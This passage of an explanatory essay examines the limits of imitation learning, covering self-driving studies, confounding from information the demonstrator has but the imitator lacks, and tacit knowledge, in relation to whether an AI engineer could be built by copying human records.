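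The researchers then adapted the student to real sensor data and compared it with networks of the same design that had learned from human driving. In HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic images, the simpler design scored 33.2 out of 100 with the teacher's help and 20.7 with human examples. The stronger design scored 38.5 with the teacher's help and 35.7 with human examples, and another version trained on human driving reached 38.1. In the most extreme scenarios, the stronger design scored higher with human examples, 32.5 to 21.6. Correcting a student's own mistakes clearly helped the simpler network but gave the stronger one only a small advantage overall.

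### When plain cloning is enough

For more than a decade, researchers commonly took the T² bound as a reason to expect plain cloning to do badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, also the usual loss for training language models, and asked how much worse than the expert the imitator would do after n complete demonstrations.

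Their result needs three conditions. The demonstrator must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. The set of policies that the network can represent, Π, must include the demonstrator's own policy. And the imitator must use one set of weights throughout the drive instead of learning each moment separately. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator falls short of the demonstrator by at most

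8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a drive can earn and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, this is about 153R/n, so 15,300 recorded drives would keep the shortfall below one per cent of the maximum, whether each drive lasted a minute or an hour. A real network can represent vastly more than a million policies, so the example illustrates the formula and says nothing about how many drives a car company needs.

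The proof is about whole drives rather than single decisions. Until the imitator and demonstrator first disagree, it makes no difference which of them is driving, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in the drive is the same on the demonstrator's drives, which were recorded, as on the imitator's. The imitator can do worse than the demonstrator only if they disagree, and then by at most R. With the logarithmic loss, the chance of any disagreement shrinks as n grows, however long the drives are.

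This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell's result, which starts from an error rate per decision. In the earlier example, the imitator erred once in 10,000 decisions. If instead it had a one in 10,000 chance of departing from the demonstrator even once during the whole drive, the extra cost would be at most 0.0001 × 6,000 = 0.6, the same as DAgger's figure. This standard is far more demanding, but Foster and colleagues show that an imitator can meet it with enough demonstrations if the conditions hold.

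They tested the theory on several tasks, including a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. In those two, longer episodes did not make the imitator noticeably worse. But in both, the demonstrator was a neural network and the imitator had the same design, so the imitator was certain to be able to represent the policy it was copying. In another task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complicated demonstrator, and the imitator did worse as the sequences got longer.

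Human drivers do not fit these conditions well. The same driver may brake early one day and late the next. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary like this, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the drive's length, and no method of questioning the demonstrator avoids this in general. The network may also be unable to represent what the driver does, especially if she reacted to something the sensors missed, and the remaining error can then again grow with the length of the drive. The theory is a good reason to try cloning with a lot of data, but it does not guarantee that the result will be safe on a road.

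### Three driving studies from 2018 to 2022

Waymo ran into these difficulties with ChauffeurNet, which Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained in 2018 on about 30 million examples of human driving, roughly 60 days' worth. Other software gave the network a simplified view of the scene from above, so it did not have to interpret camera images, and a separate controller turned its planned path into steering and braking. Even so, the team found that plain cloning was not enough for complex situations.

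Their solution resembled Pomerleau's. They took recorded paths, pushed the car off course in the middle and computed a smooth path back. Some of these altered paths led off the road or into other cars, which almost never happens in recorded driving, so they also added penalties to the loss for collisions and for leaving the road. A network that learns from these penalties is no longer only imitating drivers. In simulation, the improved network coped better with a parked car in its lane and with being knocked off course, and it also drove a real car on a test track.

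ChauffeurNet's developers also had to stop the network from taking a shortcut. A car that has been slowing down for the past second will probably go on slowing down, so a network given the car's recent motion can predict the driver's actions well without using the traffic light. The developers therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this kind of shortcut with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings from this car learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving almost perfectly, but when it drives the car itself it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

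"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments in video games and simulated control tasks that added the demonstrator's previous action to what the imitator could see. The imitators performed worse with this information, although it was accurate. The paper's remedy was to train a policy that could ignore any chosen part of its input, then find out which parts to ignore by letting the policy act for a few episodes or by asking the demonstrator. Recordings alone could not show that a driving policy should ignore the dashboard's brake light, for example, because the light and the braking always occur together in them.

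The third study, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also came from Waymo. Lu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning that used a simple reward to penalise collisions and driving off the road. They sorted the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, which the recordings covered well. In the hardest scenes, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38 per cent. Imitation remained useful in the combined method because it kept the car's behaviour close to what other road users expect, which is hard to express as a reward.

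### More recordings and larger networks

These three studies used far less data and computing power than companies have today. Two large studies from 2025 give mixed evidence on whether more of both would solve the problem.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They left out every mile driven by the software to keep the quality high, so the miles Waymo's taxis now cover with nobody at the wheel would not add to such a dataset. They trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users from the previous five seconds. Like ChauffeurNet, these networks received a processed description of the scene instead of raw images.

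The prediction error fell steadily as computation increased, roughly following a power law plus a constant. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the error above the constant by about the same proportion. The best use of ten times the computation was a network about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. More computation would not remove the constant. Some of it may be real unpredictability, since nobody can know for certain whether the car ahead will turn, but the researchers suspect that the limited data and the details missing from the processed description also contribute.

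The networks then drove in simulation for 30 seconds at a time, making ten decisions a second. Failures also fell as a power law towards a constant. This is the best evidence so far that more imitation leads to better driving as well as better prediction. But a run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The measure therefore partly rewards resemblance to the driver, which is what the networks were trained to do. Each run also lasted only 300 decisions, which gives errors little time to compound.

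Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) report less encouraging results in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their network predicted the car's path over the next three seconds directly from camera images. They trained it on datasets that doubled in size from 16 hours of driving to 8,192. The last doubling reduced the average error at the end of the path from 93.6 centimetres to 91.2. They estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and a 5 per cent improvement about 273,000. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours, so network size was part of the problem.

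The networks did worse in simulation. Naumann and colleagues tested them on two motorway routes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane, and measured how far each drove before leaving the road. The distance increased until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, although the networks' predictions kept improving. More varied images did not help, nor did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. The researchers attribute the gap between prediction and driving partly to compounding errors and suggest DAgger as one remedy.

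The two studies differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Waymo had 55 times as much data and a tidier input, and its simulated runs were short. NVIDIA's network learned from real images but was tested on simulated ones, which may explain some of the plateau. It also had no information about the past, because its developers wanted to prevent the shortcut that ChauffeurNet had taken. Rowe and colleagues maintain that the weaknesses of cloning are intrinsic and do not disappear with more data. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, given Waymo's falling failure rate and the proof by Foster and colleagues, but neither study gives evidence that recordings alone would make a car safe enough to drive by itself.

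The most obvious gap in the recordings is the shortage of dangerous moments. At the human rate of one injury crash in about 265,000 miles, Waymo's 5.6 million miles would contain about 21, and probably fewer because safety drivers are careful. A developer can give rare events more weight in training, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding driving at random. But someone has to decide which scenarios matter and how to get them. If no recording exists, the developer must invent the example, as Pomerleau did, or let the car practise in simulation.

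### The work that no driver does

None of these results counts against Shah's objection, which is about the engineers' work. Engineers noticed each of these failures and responded to it. Pomerleau worked out that good drivers never demonstrate recovering from mistakes, and the ChauffeurNet team realised that its network was predicting from the car's past motion. Recordings of people driving don't contain this kind of reasoning.

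The results would matter more if developers tried to create the AI engineer by cloning engineers from records of their work. Building a car takes years of decisions that depend on one another, and an early mistake could lead the imitator into a project unlike any in the records. The seriousness of such a mistake depends on u, the harm it does when a competent person takes over afterward. A programming error that a test catches the same afternoon does very little harm, but a bad choice of sensors may go unnoticed for years, until the company has built a fleet around it.

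Engineers could also act as the demonstrators in DAgger by reviewing the imitator's unfinished work and saying what they would have done next. That would be expensive, but it is safer than letting a half-trained car drift towards the kerb, and senior engineers already do something similar for junior ones. But the reviewers could pass on only what they could put into words. The records would also have to contain what the engineers acted on, and no instrument captures an engineer's reasons the way a camera behind the windscreen captures most of what a driver sees.

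## Copying people who see or can do more than the copier

Someone who copies an engineer's decisions without knowing her reasons will sometimes decide wrongly, however carefully he copies. For a system trained by copying, this gives the data-access reply an exact form. Suppose a demonstrator acts on what the records show, o, and also on something they leave out, h. This h is hidden information. Her policy is π(a | o, h), but the records contain only o and a, so the most an imitator can learn from them is her average behaviour over cases that look the same:

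P(a | o) = Σ_h P(h | o) · π(a | o, h)

The reply is then that an imitator can reproduce this average perfectly and still do worse than the demonstrator. This can happen when h affects both her choice and the result, and o does not reveal h. Small errors that add up over a drive are a separate problem, because this one can occur even when the imitator makes no copying errors.

### A trader with a private signal

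*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader who can always tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from data that nobody else has. She always profits by buying before a rise and selling before a fall. A model learns from her trades and their results, but its training data doesn't include the information she acts on. In that data, the same opening situation leads to "buy, profit" half the time and "sell, profit" the other half.

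If the model then trades by doing what it predicts she would do, it lacks her signal, so it buys or sells at random and makes a profit half the time. It still predicts a profit after every trade, as if it had the signal, because every trade in its data made one.

The false predictions arise because the model treats its own action as evidence. When the trader buys, her purchase shows that the stock is about to rise. When the model buys, it has in effect tossed a coin, and the chance of a rise is still one half. But it has only ever seen her purchases, so it draws the same conclusion from its own. For a result s after an action a, the two probabilities are

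- learned from the trader's records: Σ_h P(s | a, h) · P(h | a)
- true when the model acts: Σ_h P(s | a, h) · P(h)

With a = buy, P(rise | buy) is 1 and P(rise) is 0.5, which is the whole difference between certain profit and even odds.

Douglas and colleagues took this mechanism from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. A model of the expert picks a box at random, then assigns probability 1 to the prize being inside. The paper corrects this by treating the model's own action as an intervention, which is not evidence about anything that came before it. The model can still learn from what happens after it acts.

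When the imitating model has to choose repeatedly, the mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knew the best arm and chose it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose arm 1 is the best, and the imitator tries arm 3 and wins nothing. An expert would be six times as likely to choose arm 3 if arm 3 were the best as if arm 1 were. A loss on arm 3 is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best as if arm 1 is. An imitator that counts its own choice as evidence of which arm is best multiplies 6 by 1/3 and gets 2, so choosing arm 3 and losing doubles the odds it gives to arm 3 over arm 1. An imitator that ignores its own choice cuts those odds to a third. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs of each kind. The imitators that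 counted their own choices settled on a wrong arm in two of their three runs, while the others found the best arm every time. Three runs prove little, but the arithmetic shows why the first kind gets stuck.

### An invented example from a car company

In a hypothetical example, an engineer decides whether each new build of the driving software goes to the company's cars. She runs a private test on a closed track and ships the build only if it passes, which happens 70 per cent of the time. The log records her decision as "ship" or "hold" but does not record the test.

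An imitator that has learned the log perfectly ships 70 per cent of builds, but it cannot tell which ones. Its decisions fall out like this:

| | Build would pass (70%) | Build would fail (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator ships | 49% | 21% |
| Imitator holds | 21% | 9% |

The imitator ships a failing build 21 per cent of the time, while the engineer never does, and it agrees with her 58 per cent of the time (49 plus 9). If the log also recorded how shipped builds did on the road, all of hers would have done well, and the imitator would predict that its own would too. An imitator that always made her most common choice would agree with her more often, 70 per cent of the time, but it would ship every failing build. How often an imitator agrees with the engineer is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

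A longer log would not help. After a million entries, the imitator would know the 70 per cent to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and it would still ship failing builds 21 per cent of the time. A larger network would not help either, since the imitator already predicts the log as well as anything could. A second company could have an identical log even if all its builds were good and its engineer held 30 per cent of them at random to save her team work. Copying her would do no harm, but the logs give no way to tell the two companies apart. Ortega and colleagues make the same point in general terms, writing that the problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events. Adding a column of test results to the log would help more than adding any number of entries.

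### When copying still works

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out exactly when an imitator can count on matching a demonstrator. It assumes the developers have a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from each fact to the facts it influences. Its simplest result justifies ordinary behaviour cloning when the imitator sees everything the demonstrator acts on.

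If the imitator sees less than she does, it needs a set of visible facts that explains the whole connection between her choice and the result, except for the choice's own effect. Someone who knew those facts would learn nothing more about the build from hearing her decision. If such a set exists, the imitator should copy how her choices depend on those facts. If none exists, the diagram allows worlds in which every imitator does worse than she does. Zhang and colleagues prove this with pairs of worlds that produce the same records but require different policies, much like the two companies above. The build example has no such set, because her decision to hold a build is evidence, beyond the visible facts, that it would fail.

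The paper's example uses drone recordings of a motorway. The driver brakes partly because of the tail light of the car in front, which a drone overhead does not record. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver scores 1 and a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour scores 0.5, no better than chance.

Hidden information is harmless if it affects the choice but not the result. If the engineer held builds on days when she wanted to leave early, the imitator could copy how often she held them without shipping anything dangerous. Hidden information is also harmless if the imitator can work it out from what it sees. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, and an imitator with cameras but no microphone. With cameras on every side, the imitator can tell from the surrounding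 cars when a horn would sound, and can match the driver. Without the side cameras, it scores 0.5 and the driver scores 1. The paper also extends the conditions for successful imitation to a series of decisions, where a later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake irrelevant.

A fact hidden from the copier can matter at some moments and not at others. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of a driver who responds to a speed limit that the imitator cannot see. Copying her fails in general, but in heavy traffic the limit no longer affects how she drives.

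Giving the imitator more information can also make it do worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an adapted version of the motorway data. An imitator that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the driver's results almost exactly, at a distance of 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. When the imitator also used the braking of a car on the left, the distance rose to 0.29. That braking depended partly on the weather, which also affected the results, so using it created a misleading link between the driver's choices and the results.

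Even when the condition fails, the imitator can sometimes still succeed, depending on the numbers in the data. Suppose an action affects the result only through something on record, such as the faults reported in a build's first week, and the data show how actions change it. The imitator can then look for a policy that produces the demonstrator's usual pattern of faults, which would match her results on average without making the same choices. This would not work in the build example, because without the test the imitator cannot ship as many builds as she does and have none of them fail.

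Recent work has taken these ideas to harder tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested imitators on simulated robots walking through mazes. The imitator could not see which way its body was facing, and wind disturbed its compass. In the recordings, the compass reading correlated with the expert's turns. When the wind changed, imitators that relied on the compass walked into walls, and every method that did not account for hidden causes had a success rate near zero. The two new methods averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success, but their imitators had practised in the simulator and been given a causal diagram that showed they should ignore the compass. An older cloning method with the same kind of help reached 89 per cent of the expert's success in a medium-sized maze, 71 per cent in a large one and 31 per cent with a humanoid robot.

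### Learning the hidden fact by acting

Sometimes the imitator can discover the hidden fact. A driver in an unfamiliar car doesn't know how sharply it brakes, but she does after a few stops. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied tasks like this, where the hidden fact stays the same and the history gradually reveals it. They proved that if early mistakes are recoverable, an imitator that trains on situations its own actions led to, as in DAgger, can eventually match the expert's average performance, but plain cloning has no such guarantee.

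The researchers tested this with the five-armed machine. The interactive imitator matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. In some settings the plain cloner picked an arm at random and repeated it for 2,000 rounds, so it was right only one time in five. The researchers also used two simulated running tasks in which only the expert knew the target speed from the start. When they gave the cloner the last five time steps as well as the present one, it did worse than with the present one alone, because it tended to repeat its previous action.

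*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also uses history to correct for facts that only the expert sees and for disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. But history helps little with the builds, because each build has its own test result. The imitator learns nothing about Tuesday's build from finding out that Monday's was faulty.

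The imitator can at least stop making false predictions. Ortega and colleagues proposed training in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact says what she would have done. This resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger matters less as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the bias from hidden information remains even with a perfect predictor and unlimited data. They wrote that removing the bias using recordings alone was an open problem.

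Douglas and colleagues showed that the expert is not needed if the model can act and see what really happens. They retrain the model on records of its own choices and the actual results. Those choices do not depend on the hidden fact, so the new records contain the correct probabilities. The retrained trader would correctly expect to profit half the time, but retraining would not make it profit more often.

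In their experiment, a player flips a padlock's 15 switches one at a time until they match a secret code. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, but the other five vary. The experts in the training data always know the full code. A small network built like a language model learned from their games and then played by itself. Retraining it on its own games cut the error in its predictions that the lock would open from 1.39 to 0.18, but raised its success rate only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A network trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05 per cent of games, so copying the experts had taught the model a great deal, but neither copying nor retraining gave it the correct settings for the five switches that vary. Those switches have only 32 possible combinations, and a player with enough turns could try them all. The experts never had to search like that, so their games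 contain no example of it.

Douglas and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem, but it concerns a different kind of hidden fact, the player's skill. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the players in the data choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the rest. If it started with a diamond, it would go on to play two more diamonds and win every time.

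The theorem covers tasks of fixed length in which the model sees the full state and starts with some chance of taking every action. If developers repeatedly retrain the model on its own successful games, its policy converges on an optimal one. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues also retrained the model twice on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83. A log that mixed the work of strong and weak engineers could cause the same problem, because an imitator would avoid ambitious designs that succeed only if someone competent finishes them.

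In the build example, the same procedure makes the imitator ship more failing builds. Suppose a decision counts as successful if the engineer would have made it too. The imitator starts by shipping 70 per cent of builds. It ships 84 per cent after one round of retraining on its successes, 93 per cent after two, and eventually all of them. Shipping everything is the best policy for agreeing with her without seeing the test result, and it raises agreement from 58 to 70 per cent. But it also raises the share of all builds that fail the test and are shipped anyway from 21 to 30 per cent. If the developers counted shipping a failing build as much worse than delaying a good one, the imitator would learn to hold everything. In either case, retraining only finds the best policy for an imitator that can't see the test result.

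### When the copier cannot do what the person does

In the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses a safety proposal based on copying, in which an AI predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. One objection is that the user has inputs the AI lacks. Christiano replies that these are "naturally absorbed into the prediction problem", since the AI can try to predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings.

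He is right that the prediction problem remains well defined. For the builds, the best prediction from the log is 70 per cent "ship" and 30 per cent "hold". But the AI has to act on this prediction, and without the input the engineer has, it ships some builds that would fail the test. The engineer never does this, so copying her loses what Christiano describes as the main attraction of copying, the assurance that the AI never does anything its user would not do.

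A stricter version of his set-up would solve this. He suggests thinking of the user, here the engineer, as operating the AI by remote control, and developers could let her see only what the AI sees. The imitator would then have all her inputs, which would satisfy Zhang and colleagues' simplest condition. But without her track test the engineer would make worse decisions, and the imitator would only match those.

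Christiano thinks the objection about inputs is not too serious. He worries more that a machine may be unable to do what the person does, even if it sees everything. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can knock them over just as she does.

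By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person most closely by failing every time. A robot that always fails matches the person in 5 per cent of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is also lowest when the robot always fails. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the person's, it is then ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, but it is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does.

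This result depends on treating a slow stack and a fast one as different. A measure based on where the blocks end up would count them as nearly the same and would favour stacking slowly. But the developers would then have decided that the finished pile matters and the speed does not, which they could not have learned from the recordings. Christiano proposes giving up exact copying and having the machine maximise either how good the outcome is or a rater's score for how well it has reproduced the intended behaviour. He calls this the only response that "we really understand at the moment", though he worries about the risks of maximisation.

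The same thing could happen with software. Suppose an engineer usually repairs a fault with a short, elegant patch and occasionally gives up and restores the old version. An AI that can restore the old version perfectly, but can repair the fault only with a long, clumsy rewrite, would copy her most closely by always giving up, even though her manager would much prefer the rewrite.

### An agent that can ask

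In the build example, a new employee who saw builds held for no visible reason would ask the engineer how she decides, and once he had the test results he could make the same decisions. A human-level AI could do that too, if someone answered. If the company refused to share the results, the AI would agree with the engineer at most 70 per cent of the time. The same limit would apply to an equally able person, because it comes from not having the results.

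The other limits come from copying. A person who guesses which way a stock will move knows that she guessed, and does not treat her guess as proof that the price will rise. An engineer would not choose to fail at stacking blocks because failure was the part of the demonstration she could reproduce best. Shah's hypothetical AI lacks nothing that human engineers have, so it would not make these mistakes, but they could still be obstacles to building that AI by copying alone. Douglas and colleagues suggest that further training on a language model's own outputs, which is how developers turn it into an assistant, may already reduce both the false predictions and the excessive caution. They tested this only on small networks in simple games.

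An AI might even learn to ask for information by copying, provided the records show people asking. If the log read "asked for the track result, passed, shipped", an imitator could learn the whole sequence and would have the result when it needed it. But people rarely ask for what they already know, and the engineer never asks anyone for the result of her own test. An imitator would learn more about asking from records of newcomers, who have to find things out, than from records of experts. Even if the AI learns to ask, the engineer may have no test result to send if she held back a build because something about the way the car took a bend bothered her.

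## What engineers know but do not write down

An engineer may be right to hold back a software build because of how the car took a bend, even if she cannot say why. If she is usually right, her company relies on knowledge that is not in its files, and an AI that has read every file will still lack it. Unwritten knowledge is therefore the best support for the data-access reply, though how much it helps depends on why the knowledge is unwritten. A trade secret, for example, is easier to pass on than a physical skill such as balance.

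### Polanyi's bicycle and Collins's three kinds

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, called this tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, for example, but usually can't say how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. When the bicycle starts to tip, the rider steers towards the side she is falling to, and the curve she needs depends on her lean and her speed. In modern notation,

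1/r = g · tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rider who tips by five degrees needs a curve with a radius of about nine metres at 10 kilometres an hour, and about 36 metres at 20. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and someone who had only memorised it would fall off.

Polanyi saw the same thing in industry. In Hungary he watched a new imported machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

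The British sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, most fully in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but don't, whether because they want to keep it secret, assume that everybody knows it, or don't realise that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the cyclist's balance. Collins thought that only the limits of human brains and muscles keep people from using Polanyi's rule. In weak enough gravity, a bicycle would fall so slowly that the rider could calculate each correction, and a fast computer can do this on Earth.

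Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in that community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, where the rider has to understand what a driver's glance means and how strictly people follow the rules, which varies by country. He saw no way for a machine to acquire this knowledge, because it would have to take part in a society whose conventions keep changing. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, go further and define all of scientists' tacit knowledge as knowledge they can gain only through social interaction. If they are right, an AI could not get this knowledge from reading alone, but it might get it by working with people.

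### The laser that nobody built from the papers

Collins reached these ideas by studying physicists. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser, the TEA laser, from Canada to Britain. The laser worked at ordinary air pressure, where electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running early in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have, and someone who had built one before could make the simple version in a few days.

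In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The British laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how he traced involved someone moving to another laboratory for an extended period. Intermediaries could not pass on the know-how unless they had built the laser themselves. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

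In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave an example of what a visitor learned. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (resistance to changes in current) for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram, which doesn't show wire length, would put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire would be too long.

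The laboratories with working lasers didn't always know what mattered either. One gave visitors equations for the shape of the electrodes and left them thinking that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found such precise machining impossible, and Collins estimates that it could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. One of the developers told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

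Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. The British universities competed with one another, and a physicist might answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing more. Scientists also admitted that they wrote articles to show their success without letting others catch up. The study is therefore better evidence of what people had not written down by 1971 than of what they cannot write down. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory planned to build a laser from it, but telephoned the people who wrote it first to check the measurements, and changed its plans after the call.

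Collins also mentions in a footnote that a British government laboratory and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. He accepts that a laboratory could reinvent it without contact, or even without the papers. Physicists who lacked the Canadians' know-how could evidently work some of it out with their own equipment.

Most of what the visitors learned was relational, meaning that it could have been written down but wasn't. For example, once somebody knew that the wire had to be short, they could tell others in one sentence. A human-level AI with only the early articles would probably have failed, as human physicists did. The study gives no reason to think that it would have failed after a visit, or after a few months with its own laboratory.

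### Driving as the standard example

In 2004, the year no vehicle finished DARPA's first desert race, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which work computers would take over. They expected computers to do well at tasks with known rules, such as arithmetic, and badly at recognising patterns for which nobody could state the rules. Their example of the second kind was driving in traffic. A truck driver takes in a constant stream of sights, sounds and touch. A programmer could start with a video camera, but would then need rules for interpreting the pictures, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering all the rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic.

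Levy and Murnane were right in 2004 that nobody could write down all the rules of driving, but programmers turned out not to need them. Six years later Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over.

*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), by the economist David Autor, argues that the tasks people understand only tacitly are the hardest to automate, however easy they feel. It describes two ways to deal with this. Engineers can simplify the machine's surroundings so that it needs less judgement, or they can let it learn from examples. A program can learn to recognise chairs, for instance, from thousands of labelled pictures without anyone defining a chair. Autor thought the results of machine learning were still uneven. He compared Google's car to a train on invisible tracks and saw it mainly as an example of the first approach,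 because it relied on highly detailed maps that people had prepared.

Today's self-driving cars use both methods. They still keep to mapped areas, and they use networks trained on recordings to recognise cyclists and predict their movements. Machine learning also lets computers routinely recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example of a skill people have but cannot explain.

Driving is unusually well suited to learning by example, because millions of people do it every day and a mistake usually shows within seconds. But a company decides only a few times in its history whether its cars need lidar. Machines' success in overcoming Polanyi's paradox for driving is therefore only modest evidence that they can overcome it for engineering.

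### Evidence that machines can learn it

The economists Ide and Talamàs are more confident. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), they argue that AI blurs the line between knowledge that people can write down and knowledge that they can't. A system that learns from examples stores what it has learned in its weights, which makes the knowledge "codifiable to machines but not humans". A firm can then run as many copies of the trained model as its computers allow, so use of the knowledge is no longer limited by how many people an expert can advise in a day.

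Ide and Talamàs assume this without testing it. In their mathematical model, every person and AI agent has a level of knowledge and can solve any problem that is not too difficult for that level. The model then determines who does which job and what people earn. This is a reasonable simplification for studying wages, but it means that whoever knows more can solve everything that a less knowledgeable person can. The model cannot represent a junior engineer who knows a fact about her company's brakes that a professor of engineering doesn't, and the data-access reply is about facts like that.

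*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 human customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant that followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. The assistant had learned from past conversations, with information about how they ended and which agents were the company's best. The company gave it to different groups at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet.

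Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30 per cent. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Weaker agents also began to write more like the strongest ones. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

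The researchers conclude that the assistant had picked up some of the best agents' unwritten practices and passed them on. Their results support this well, because nobody had given the assistant a list of those practices. But a support chat is close to an ideal record, because it contains almost everything the agent and the customer told each other and usually shows whether the problem was solved. Little of the information behind the agent's choice was hidden from the model. The assistant also had a very large number of chats to learn from, whereas no car company has chosen its sensors thousands of times.

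### Reasons that leave no trace in the code

Mary Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the opposite case in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a keynote for a software engineering conference. She argues that AI models learn only from "digital shadows", the traces that work leaves in accessible records. The code shows what the designers decided, but often nothing shows why. Shaw separates implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and people often can't put into words.

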